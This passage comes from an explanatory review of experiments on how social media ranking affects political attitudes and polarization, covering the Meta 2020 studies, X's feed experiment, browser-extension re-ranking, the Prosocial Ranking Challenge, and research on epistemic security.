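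The null results may partly reflect how little politics Facebook users saw. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, the control group saw 143 items a day from like-minded sources and the treatment group saw 92. Political content made up about 13.5% of participants' feeds. If it was equally common among the 51 items removed, the treatment group lost about seven like-minded political items a day. They still had television, friends and other websites, and they engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts that remained. Nyhan and colleagues add that persuasion is difficult, especially during a presidential campaign.

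### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

The control group's feed also changed during the experiments. Around the election, Meta introduced what it called "break glass" measures to slow viral content and tighten moderation of inflammatory posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 such changes and criticise Guess and colleagues for not reporting them in the chronological feed study.

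Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which seemed to show that Facebook's ranking protected people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that temporary measures may therefore explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

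By a rough calculation, without the emergency measures the ranked feed might have contained 22% fewer posts from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed, instead of 41% fewer. For every 100 such posts in a chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length contained 59. If the measures cut the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, without affecting the chronological feed, the ranked feed would otherwise have contained 59 / 0.76, or about 78. The true correction could be smaller, because the drop began about six weeks into the experiment. It is also uncertain because Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently, and because a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

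Guess and colleagues had warned in their paper that the results might differ with another ranking system, and they answered the critique in a letter to *Science*. Their warning was correct, but to apply it, readers needed to know that the system had changed during the study. Courthouse News reports that Meta told the journal's editor-in-chief it had been open about the measures. Wagner told the editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

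The critique weakens the claim about misinformation more than it weakens the null results on attitudes. If Facebook's ranked feed contained unusually little misinformation after the election, comparing it with a chronological feed could have missed harm done by the ordinary ranking. This is less of a problem for the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, because both groups in each experiment had ranked feeds and the emergency measures probably affected both.

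### Turning X's ranking on and off

X lets all users choose between a ranked "For You" feed and a "Following" feed, which was chronological in 2023. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could therefore assign people to either feed without X's help.

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023 they completed a survey that recorded which feed they already used, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed for about seven weeks and completing another survey. Of the 6,043 people who began, 4,965 finished. Their average age was about 50, 46% were Democrats and 21% were Republicans.

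About three quarters of participants had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological feed, so random assignment produced two experiments. The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed, separately for the 1,206 who had been on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who had been on the ranked feed.

| Effect, in s.d. | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
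|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Overall index of political attitudes | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first five effects of turning the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off was. The overall index combines all the questions about policy and current events, which guards against picking out a chance result from many questions. Its 95% confidence interval for turning the ranking on is 0.04 to 0.21 s.d., so the true effect could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to nearly twice it.

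In the survey, agreement with Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, averaged 42.5% among people who switched to the ranked feed and 37.8% among those who stayed on the chronological one. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common among those who switched, at 40.9% compared with 33.4%.

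These shifts came almost entirely from Republicans and independents, though Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

### What the ranked feed showed

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The researchers used Llama 3, a language model, to label the posts.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
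|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, as expected in a sample with twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But after accounting for differences between users, Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking raised the share of conservative posts by about 20% and the share of liberal posts by only 3%. It also cut posts from news outlets by more than half. The experiment cannot show whether the shift in opinion came from seeing more conservative posts, less conventional news or both.

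Exposure alone doesn't explain who changed their mind. Among Democrats, ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%. Among Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet it was their opinions that changed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and independents were more receptive to conservative messages.

### Why turning the ranking off did not reverse the effect

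Too few participants cannot explain why turning the ranking off had no effect, since this half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other half. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 s.d. for the overall index. The estimate should have been around −0.12 if turning the ranking off had reversed the effect of turning it on.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the ranking was on. With permission, they collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative accounts (by 0.17 s.d.) and more conservative activists (by 0.18 s.d.) than those who had stayed on the chronological feed, but not more liberal accounts or news outlets. People who turned the ranking off kept following much the same accounts as before.

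These choices also shape the chronological feed, so their influence continues after someone leaves the ranked one. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had been assigned to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts, and 28% more by conservative activists, than the feeds of people who had never switched. No such difference existed before the experiment.

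The raw averages also fit this explanation. After seven weeks, agreement with Republican priorities was 42.5% among people newly switched to the ranked feed and 43.3% among people who had used it all along. For negative views of Zelensky, the figures were 40.9% and 41.0%. It looks as though ranking had already changed the long-term users' views as much as it was going to, the change lasted after ranking was turned off, and the new users caught up. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so this comparison is only suggestive.

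The main rival explanation for the asymmetry is that the two halves of the experiment contained different kinds of people. X shows people the ranked feed by default, so those using the chronological feed before the experiment had chosen it. They were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news, and ranking may affect such people more. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's social characteristics, and the results held. They also found no sign that people who resembled chronological users in these characteristics responded differently. They concede that these checks cannot rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

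People may also have kept their new opinions without any help from the accounts they followed. Someone who becomes convinced that Zelensky is corrupt, for example, may still believe it after the posts stop. The experiment shows that ranking changed whom people followed and what they thought, but it doesn't show that following those accounts made the opinions last. To test that, researchers could turn ranking on for a group, turn it off, and restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half.

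Compliance is a smaller concern. In the final survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The browser extension, which recorded the actual setting, showed 89% compliance among its users. If 15% of each group had used the other feed, a true effect of −0.12 s.d. from turning the ranking off would have appeared as about −0.08, still well outside the confidence interval. People may have exaggerated their compliance, but only a large exaggeration could have hidden a full reversal.

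People in the X experiment knew which feed they had, unlike participants in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment. Knowing this could have influenced their answers, but the researchers did not tell them the hypotheses, and it is hard to see why it would have influenced only people who turned the ranking on.

The result is harder to generalise to other platforms and periods. Politics made up about half of these users' feeds on X, far more than on Facebook in 2020, even allowing for different methods of labelling posts. The experiment ran after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has since rebuilt its ranking system. X could also have changed its ranking during the seven-week experiment without the researchers knowing, as Meta did in 2020.

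### Leaving a platform entirely

Some researchers have paid people to stop using a platform. Stopping removes both the ranking and the posts from followed accounts, so if Gauthier and colleagues are right about follows, it should change attitudes more than switching to a chronological feed.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) found that deactivating Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections reduced political polarization. Deactivation also reduced people's knowledge of the news and made them somewhat happier, and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

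A much larger experiment in 2020 did not reproduce the fall in polarization. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users as part of the Meta project. They paid 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so that both groups experienced leaving. The comparison covers the remaining five weeks.

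Deactivation reduced political participation, mainly online, but had close to zero effect on affective polarization, issue polarization and turnout. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce knowledge of general news and may also have reduced belief in misinformation. It may have lowered support for Trump, but this result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Later studies also found little evidence of a general effect on polarization. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that deactivating Facebook had no overall effect on polarization in an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. In *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything*, Zengin reports minimal effects in a randomised experiment with 4,278 people during the 2024 US presidential election.

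Gauthier and colleagues cite the two American deactivation studies from 2018 and 2020 as support for their mechanism, but the studies support it only weakly. The 2018 study found an effect on polarization, which X's ranking did not change in either direction. The 2020 study's possible effect on support for Trump is closer to what Gauthier and colleagues found, but it is uncertain.

Deactivation also changes much more than the feed. People who left Facebook in 2018 spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, which could have affected their views. If leaving a platform changes attitudes, the cause might be its users, its news or the time it takes up, rather than its ranking. Finding no change doesn't show that ranking has no effect, because an opinion that ranking produced years ago may survive five weeks away from the platform.

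These experiments also come from a few rich countries, and social media may have different effects elsewhere. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) sets out plans for a global experiment after pilots in three countries.

### What a null result from switching off can show

Suppose people start at 50 on a 100-point scale of support for some policy. A few months of ranked posts raise them to 53, and the accounts they have followed keep them there. Years later, researchers switch half of them to a chronological feed. Both groups stay at 53, so the researchers measure no effect. They would have measured the same if ranking had never changed anyone's mind, so they can't tell from this experiment whether it did.

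An experiment could distinguish them by turning the ranking on for people who have never used it, but such people are hard to find. Even X's chronological users had probably seen the ranked feed before switching away from it. If it had already affected them, Gauthier and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of first exposure.

Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of earlier or cumulative Facebook use, and they call for longer experiments and experiments with new users. They found no sign that the effect of their intervention varied with how long people had been on Facebook. This is weak evidence against lasting effects, because a feed may have most of its influence in the first few months, and almost all their participants would have been on Facebook longer than that.

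Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Milli and colleagues point out that Guess and colleagues' null result therefore does not cover changes in what people post.

Measures of polarization can also miss a change that the X experiment detected. If everyone moves 0.12 s.d. to the right, conservatives become more ideologically consistent and liberals less so, and the average change in consistency is zero. This probably did not happen in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because they also examined liberals and conservatives separately. But the possibility is a reason to measure the direction of opinions as well as how far apart people are.

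The null results for existing users who lost their ranked feed suggest that requiring platforms to offer a chronological option would not reduce polarization within three months. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed also exposed people to more untrustworthy content.

They also count against the simple theory that ranked feeds keep people angry at the other party by provoking them every day. In 2020 a chronological feed cut uncivil posts on Facebook by 43%, but affective polarization did not fall, as it should have if the anger depended on daily provocation. Lasting effects of past exposure cannot explain all the null results on affective polarization, since turning on X's ranking did not raise it either. Researchers have changed affective polarization by re-ranking X feeds with a browser extension, but they targeted hostile posts directly.

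## Experiments with rankings built by researchers

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X tested changes that a platform already offered or had agreed to make, such as a chronological feed. Researchers can test their own rankings by building an imitation of the platform or altering the real feed in the user's browser. On an imitation of YouTube, slanted recommendations had little effect on political opinions after one sitting. On real feeds, re-ranking changed how people felt about the two parties, but only by one or two points on a 100-point scale.

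### Filter bubbles built on purpose

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a website that researchers built to look and work like YouTube.

Three of the experiments followed the same plan. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and a week later they watched an opening video on the same subject. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from a random side. The site then offered four real YouTube videos to choose from, and did so again after each choice until participants had seen five videos. For some participants, three of the four options took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the others, the options were split evenly between the two sides. After an average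 of 23 minutes, participants answered the questions again.

The researchers scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. They found only two effects of slanted recommendations on policy opinions, both in the same minimum wage experiment. Conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. Slanted recommendations had no consistent effect on affective polarization.

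The opening video had more influence. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The surveys could therefore detect persuasion.

The slanted recommendations may have had little effect because they barely changed what people watched. They raised the share of like-minded videos that participants chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Each person chose four videos, so the average increase was about a quarter of a video for liberals and half a video for conservatives. Such a small shift is realistic, since people on YouTube can also ignore recommendations, but it makes the null result less surprising.

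The remaining experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed series of minimum wage videos that either stayed equally partisan or became more so. The increase had no detectable effect on opinions. Liu and colleagues also analysed YouTube's real recommendations on these subjects and found that extreme videos led to recommendations for slightly more moderate ones.

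Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who claim that algorithms polarise people. That is reasonable for claims that recommendations radicalise ordinary viewers within an evening, but less so for claims of slow change. Suppose one sitting moves a viewer by 0.005, far too little for these experiments to detect. A hundred sittings would move that viewer halfway across the scale if the effects add up, but would do almost nothing if each effect fades before the next sitting. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out long-term effects, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

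### Re-ranking a real feed in the browser

Testing slower effects requires changing the feeds people use every day. Researchers can do this with a browser extension, a small program that users add to their browser. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends their text to the researchers' server. A language model there scores each post on a trait such as hostility toward a political party. The server then reorders the posts and returns them to the browser, which displays them as the normal feed.

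Reordering a feed takes time, and people use slow websites less. Researchers therefore delay the control group's feed by the same amount, although its order does not change.

Researchers can use this method without the platform's permission, and participants still see posts meant for them. But an extension can only re-order posts that the platform has already selected, usually about 50 at a time, unless the researchers add posts from their own collection. It also doesn't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

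### Raising and lowering hostile posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used an extension on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The details are in a preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024).

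A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Before the experiment changed participants' feeds, about 11% of the posts in them counted as hostile.

The 1,256 participants kept their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next seven days, the extension changed the feeds of the treatment groups. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so treated participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

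| Effect on a scale of 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Each of the day-after results only just reached statistical significance. For the group with fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval is 0.15 to 4.06. However, the two experiments had separate participants and moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, the chance of both results being significant in the predicted directions would be about 1 in 1,600. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the next day. The researchers did not follow participants beyond that day, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth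 lasted.

The size of the effect is less certain. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile. By a rough calculation, one treatment removed 15 hostile posts a day and the other added four, yet they had similar effects. The inserted posts may have been unusually powerful, or the true effects may differ and the experiments were too small to show it.

Facebook's chronological feed had cut uncivil posts without reducing affective polarization. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all posts of a more specific kind, from feeds in which about a third of posts were political. They excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of those screened, so the effect would probably be smaller for an average X user.

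The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But the experiment could have missed a real drop in engagement. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and a lasting fall of that size would worry most companies.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had not removed any posts because removal might raise concerns about censorship. A user who kept scrolling would eventually reach the hostile posts, but for someone who reads only the top of the feed, lowering a post far enough has the same effect as removing it.

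### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared several rankings at once in a much larger and longer experiment. The organisers invited researchers to propose rankings that might improve relations between political groups. Expert judges helped select three, and the organisers added two of their own. A browser extension then applied these rankings to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American adults from September 2024 to February 2025. The sample of 9,386 people included a control group that kept the ordinary rankings.

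The organisers' two rankings re-ordered posts and comments without adding or removing any. They used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped to fund this part of the experiment. *Uprank Bridging* scored each item for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity, and sorted items by the average. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracted points for negative qualities:

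score = bridging − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Divisive persuasion here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Suppose a heartfelt but angry post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for divisive persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity. Its total is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. A milder post that scores 0.4 for bridging and zero on the other two would rank above it, although *Uprank Bridging* alone would put the angry post first.

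The other three rankings brought in new posts:

- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that a language model judged politically surprising, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with others on those subjects that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against the opinions of real people.
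- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed, and matched them to subjects the user had already been seeing.

The researchers measured affective polarization with an index that combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. For the experience index, they asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. Asterisks in the table mark results significant at the 5% level.

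| Ranking | Polarization (s.d.) | Reported experience (s.d.) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
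| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

All five rankings were estimated to reduce polarization, but the experiment was too small to show which worked best. The combined effect is tiny. A randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person with an unaltered feed about 50.8% of the time.

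The statistical evidence for the fall in polarization is also fairly weak. The 1.5-point narrowing of the thermometer gap is not significant at the 5% level on its own. The result for the full index is, with a p-value of about 0.02, but the researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The fall in polarization would not pass that test, though the worsening of people's experience would. The best reason to believe the fall is that it agrees with the result from X.

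This result is consistent with Meta's experiments. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more from showing people fewer like-minded sources, and the effect here is less than a quarter of that. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* attributes the different results to the different rankings, because Meta's experiment showed people more from the other side without selecting posts that might improve relations. This is plausible, but Meta's experiment could also have missed an effect this small.

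### Time spent, experience and what did not change

The changes in time spent look small in minutes because the average includes many people who hardly used a given platform on their computers. Relative to average use, time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, but rose by 11% on X. The researchers don't know why X differed.

The combined figures for time are almost identical to those that the supplement gives for the two bridging rankings alone, which suggests a mistake in one of the tables. A simple average across the five rankings gives smaller changes: −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The extension recorded use only on computers, so it would have missed any switch to phones by people who disliked their new feed.

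Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can reduce polarization without necessarily losing engagement. Their results support this for X, where *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization and increased time spent. On Facebook, the two rankings that significantly reduced polarization also significantly reduced time spent. *Diverse Approval* reduced average time spent on X by about 17% and had no clear effect on polarization.

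The worse experience that users reported came mostly from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may find news depressing and dislike posts that contradict their views, and that the inserted posts may have displaced ones they valued. The team also had little chance to test the rankings on users beforehand. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization almost as much as *Add News* and had no significant effect on experience, which makes it the most promising of the five rankings.

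The altered feeds did not significantly change well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for violence. They also did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, even in the *Add News* group. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The lack of change in support for violence matters because people often try to reduce hostility in order to achieve something else. Researchers disagree about whether disliking the other party leads people to accept political violence or undemocratic behaviour. This experiment found no evidence that slightly reducing that dislike makes people less accepting of either, though an effect on support for violence could have been too small to detect.

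### What 1.5 points means

Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades. Stray and colleagues therefore describe their 1.5-point reduction as reversing about two and a half years of the rise. Piccardi and colleagues make a similar comparison and equate their effects to 3 and 3.6 years of change.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison can make the effect sound larger than it is. A rise of 0.6 points a year over forty years comes to 24 points, and 1.5 points is about 6% of that. Participants' average gap was 40 points, so the new rankings would leave a gap of nearly 39. The reduction also happens only once, so if other causes kept adding 0.6 points a year, the gap would return to its old level after two and a half years, although it would still be 1.5 points smaller than without the new rankings. The confidence interval for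 the thermometer runs from a fall of 3 points to no change, which is equivalent to reversing between five years of the rise and none.

The 2.1-point result from X and the 1.5-point result from the Challenge measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party, while the Challenge measured the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other. About half of the Challenge's effect seems to have come from people cooling toward their own party. If so, warmth toward the other party rose by only about 0.7 points, a third of the effect on X. The treatment on X was also stronger, since participants had the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day and the experiment targeted the posts most likely to make them hostile.

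Conversations, quizzes and short videos reduce polarization more at first, narrowing the gap by an average of 5.4 points according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, but these effects tend to fade. A ranking continues to affect what users see for as long as the platform uses it. Participants had used the altered feeds for about three to four months by the final survey, roughly the time that users take to adjust to a change, so novelty probably doesn't explain the result. But nobody measured polarization after the extension stopped working, so the experiment cannot show whether people would remain less hostile if the old ranking returned.

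According to Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the effects would probably be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, for three reasons. The ranking would also apply on phones. People who become less polarized may share less polarizing material, which would affect their friends. Finally, politicians, journalists and other posters would have a reason to write differently.

The argument about phones is the easiest to quantify. If a participant does 40% of their scrolling on a computer, and the effect grows in proportion to exposure, extending the ranking to their phone would raise the effect from 1.5 points to nearly 4. The increase might be smaller if the first few civil posts produce most of the effect.

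Posters might become more civil, or they might learn what the classifier rewards. The Challenge team had planned to reward nuance as well, but dropped the idea because the classifier mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had used that classifier, posters could have gained an advantage by padding their posts, and the platform would have had to retrain the classifier as they adapted.

### Who stayed in the experiment

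Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 potential participants. Of these, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. The researchers think many people may have left early because they were confused about when they would be paid.

A treatment can bias an experiment's results by driving some participants away. If the altered feeds had annoyed the most partisan participants into leaving, for example, those who remained would look less polarized even if nobody's attitudes had changed. The researchers found no sign of this. Participants in every group were about equally likely to answer a later survey, and those with similar characteristics were about equally likely to stay whether or not their feed had been altered. The researchers could not check for differences in characteristics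 they had not measured.

Those who remained were still an unusual group. They used Chrome, did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer and agreed to let researchers record it. About 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. Before the new rankings began, the median user spent under three minutes a day on Facebook and about 13 seconds a day on X when using a computer. Such low use gives some support to the idea that full coverage would have a larger effect, but it also makes it a little surprising that the experiment found any effect.

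The fall in polarization may also depend on the participants who used X. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the new rankings began, the fall shrank to 0.015 s.d. and was no longer significant. But it stayed at 0.027 s.d. when they excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, so heavy users of X do not explain the result.

### Testing rankings on simulated users

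Recruitment for the Challenge cost more than $400,000, and even an experiment that large could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Simulations are cheaper and can change every user's feed at once.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave 13,835 AI agents an age, gender and level of education, and showed them feeds of 40 real posts from X. Each agent decided what to like, repost or comment on and whom to follow. The researchers tested several ways of increasing engagement with news:

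| Change to the feed | News as a share of agents' actions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two added, under celebrities' names | 15.0% |
| Two added, near the top of the feed | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues checked the simulated effect of adding news against an experiment on people and found a similar effect relative to the amount added. They did not make this comparison for the much larger effect of placing news near the top of the feed. One reason to doubt the size of that effect is that each agent received all 40 posts at once, while a person may stop scrolling before reaching the thirtieth. The effect of position may therefore reflect how a language model handles a long text more than how people read a feed. The researchers recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, but say that they cannot replace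 those tests.

In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) instead built a mathematical model from records of retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model estimates which posts each user sees, and the other estimates which of these the user retweets. Changing only the first part gives an estimate of what would have happened with a different feed.

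Researchers simulated a chronological feed for all users. Retweets fell modestly, users spread their attention over more politicians and outlets, and audiences became less separate. The simulation complements the null results on attitudes from Facebook, because an experiment that changes the feeds of a few scattered users cannot measure how separate audiences are across a whole platform. The researchers also designed a change to the feed that increased retweets while making audiences less separate, but its benefits were about a tenth as large as those of the chronological feed.

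The model treats what politicians and outlets post as fixed. It also assumes that users never retweet an account they did not retweet the month before. This leaves out newly followed accounts, which may be why the effects of X's ranking lasted. The model does not include opinions, so it cannot show whether audiences would like each other more if they were less separate.

Social networks that let outsiders run their own feeds may offer a way around some of these limits. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers could test rankings on Bluesky without the company's cooperation. Members of the Challenge team are building tools for such feeds, which would also work on phones. People would have to choose to use these feeds, so researchers would still need to assign volunteers to different ones at random.

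## Epistemic security: protecting how a society forms its beliefs

Experiments with feeds measure effects on individuals, such as whether a person dislikes the other party a little less. A society also has to make decisions together, and it can fail even when most of its members reason well. In a bank run, someone who knows the bank is sound may still withdraw their savings because they expect others to panic. Research on epistemic security studies these collective failures.

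### The 2020 definition and its crisis scenarios

The field's usual starting point is *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020), by Elizabeth Seger, Shahar Avin and colleagues. They worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which summarises the work in *Tackling misinformation during crisis*. They define a society as epistemically secure if it can dependably protect how its members produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information.

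When a new disease appears, for example, scientists work out how it spreads, and officials, journalists and platforms distribute their advice. People acquire the advice only if they come across it and pay attention, and then they must assess whether to believe it. After that they can act together, such as by staying at home when ill. A failure at one stage can waste good work at the others. *Below the Surface* (2026), which applies the definition to science, describes attacks on the production stage, such as accusations of misconduct and freedom-of-information requests that use up researchers' time.

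Seger and colleagues identified four trends that make these processes harder to protect. Hostile groups can spread false information more widely than before. Attention is scarce because information is abundant, so people who provide information weigh truth against what will get noticed. People quickly form insular communities online that reject challenges to their views. And technologies such as recommender systems make it harder to judge individual sources.

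The last trend concerns how people decide whom to believe when they have little time. Seger explains in *Exploring epistemic security* that they rely on mental shortcuts, such as checking whether many others, or people close to them, believe a claim. These shortcuts usually work well, but fake accounts can make a fringe opinion look popular. A ranked feed may add to the problem by showing a stranger's post in the same format as a newspaper's, with a count of likes beneath each.

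The evidence is stronger for some of the four trends than for others. Audits support the claim that ranking rewards attention-grabbing posts, at least on Twitter in 2023. Findings on insular communities conflict, depending on what the studies measure.

The 2020 report took its evidence from workshops and did not test the trends. In the workshops, professionals developed six hypothetical crises, including a pandemic, an economic collapse, a state campaign of fake news, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, participants mapped the people trying to cause harm, the people trying to limit it, and the public affected by both. They then looked for points where someone could intervene.

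Such maps can show how a remedy for one problem worsens another. If a platform deletes false posts about a vaccine, fewer people see them, but people who already distrust the authorities may take the deletions as proof of a cover-up. Seger and colleagues therefore advise against treating each threat as a separate problem with its own fix.

### From crisis planning to the health of democracy

In September 2025 the think tank Demos and the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security repeated the exercise with 30 experts and four new scenarios. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, January 2026) reports the results. The scenarios were a financial crash, a far-right chemical attack that false reports blame on a minority, a legal system undermined by corrupted digital records, and a foreign power that exploits its control of digital infrastructure.

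*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes the crash step by step. Hostile states exaggerate the weakness of British banks over a long period. Small but real thefts from accounts then become public, and many people take them as evidence of a cover-up, so official reassurance no longer works. Withdrawals overload the banks' systems. When one bank asks the Treasury for help, people take the request as confirmation that the banks are collapsing.

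Part of this has a precedent in 2019, when false rumours about Metro Bank led customers to withdraw money although the bank was solvent. A falling share price made the rumours believable. They circulated on WhatsApp, a messaging app, so this panic could spread without a ranked feed. The report's seven priorities are local news, media literacy, ways to verify where content came from, cybersecurity, AI risk management, crisis protocols for platforms and government preparedness. Only the crisis protocols deal directly with platforms, and they concern emergencies more than everyday ranking.

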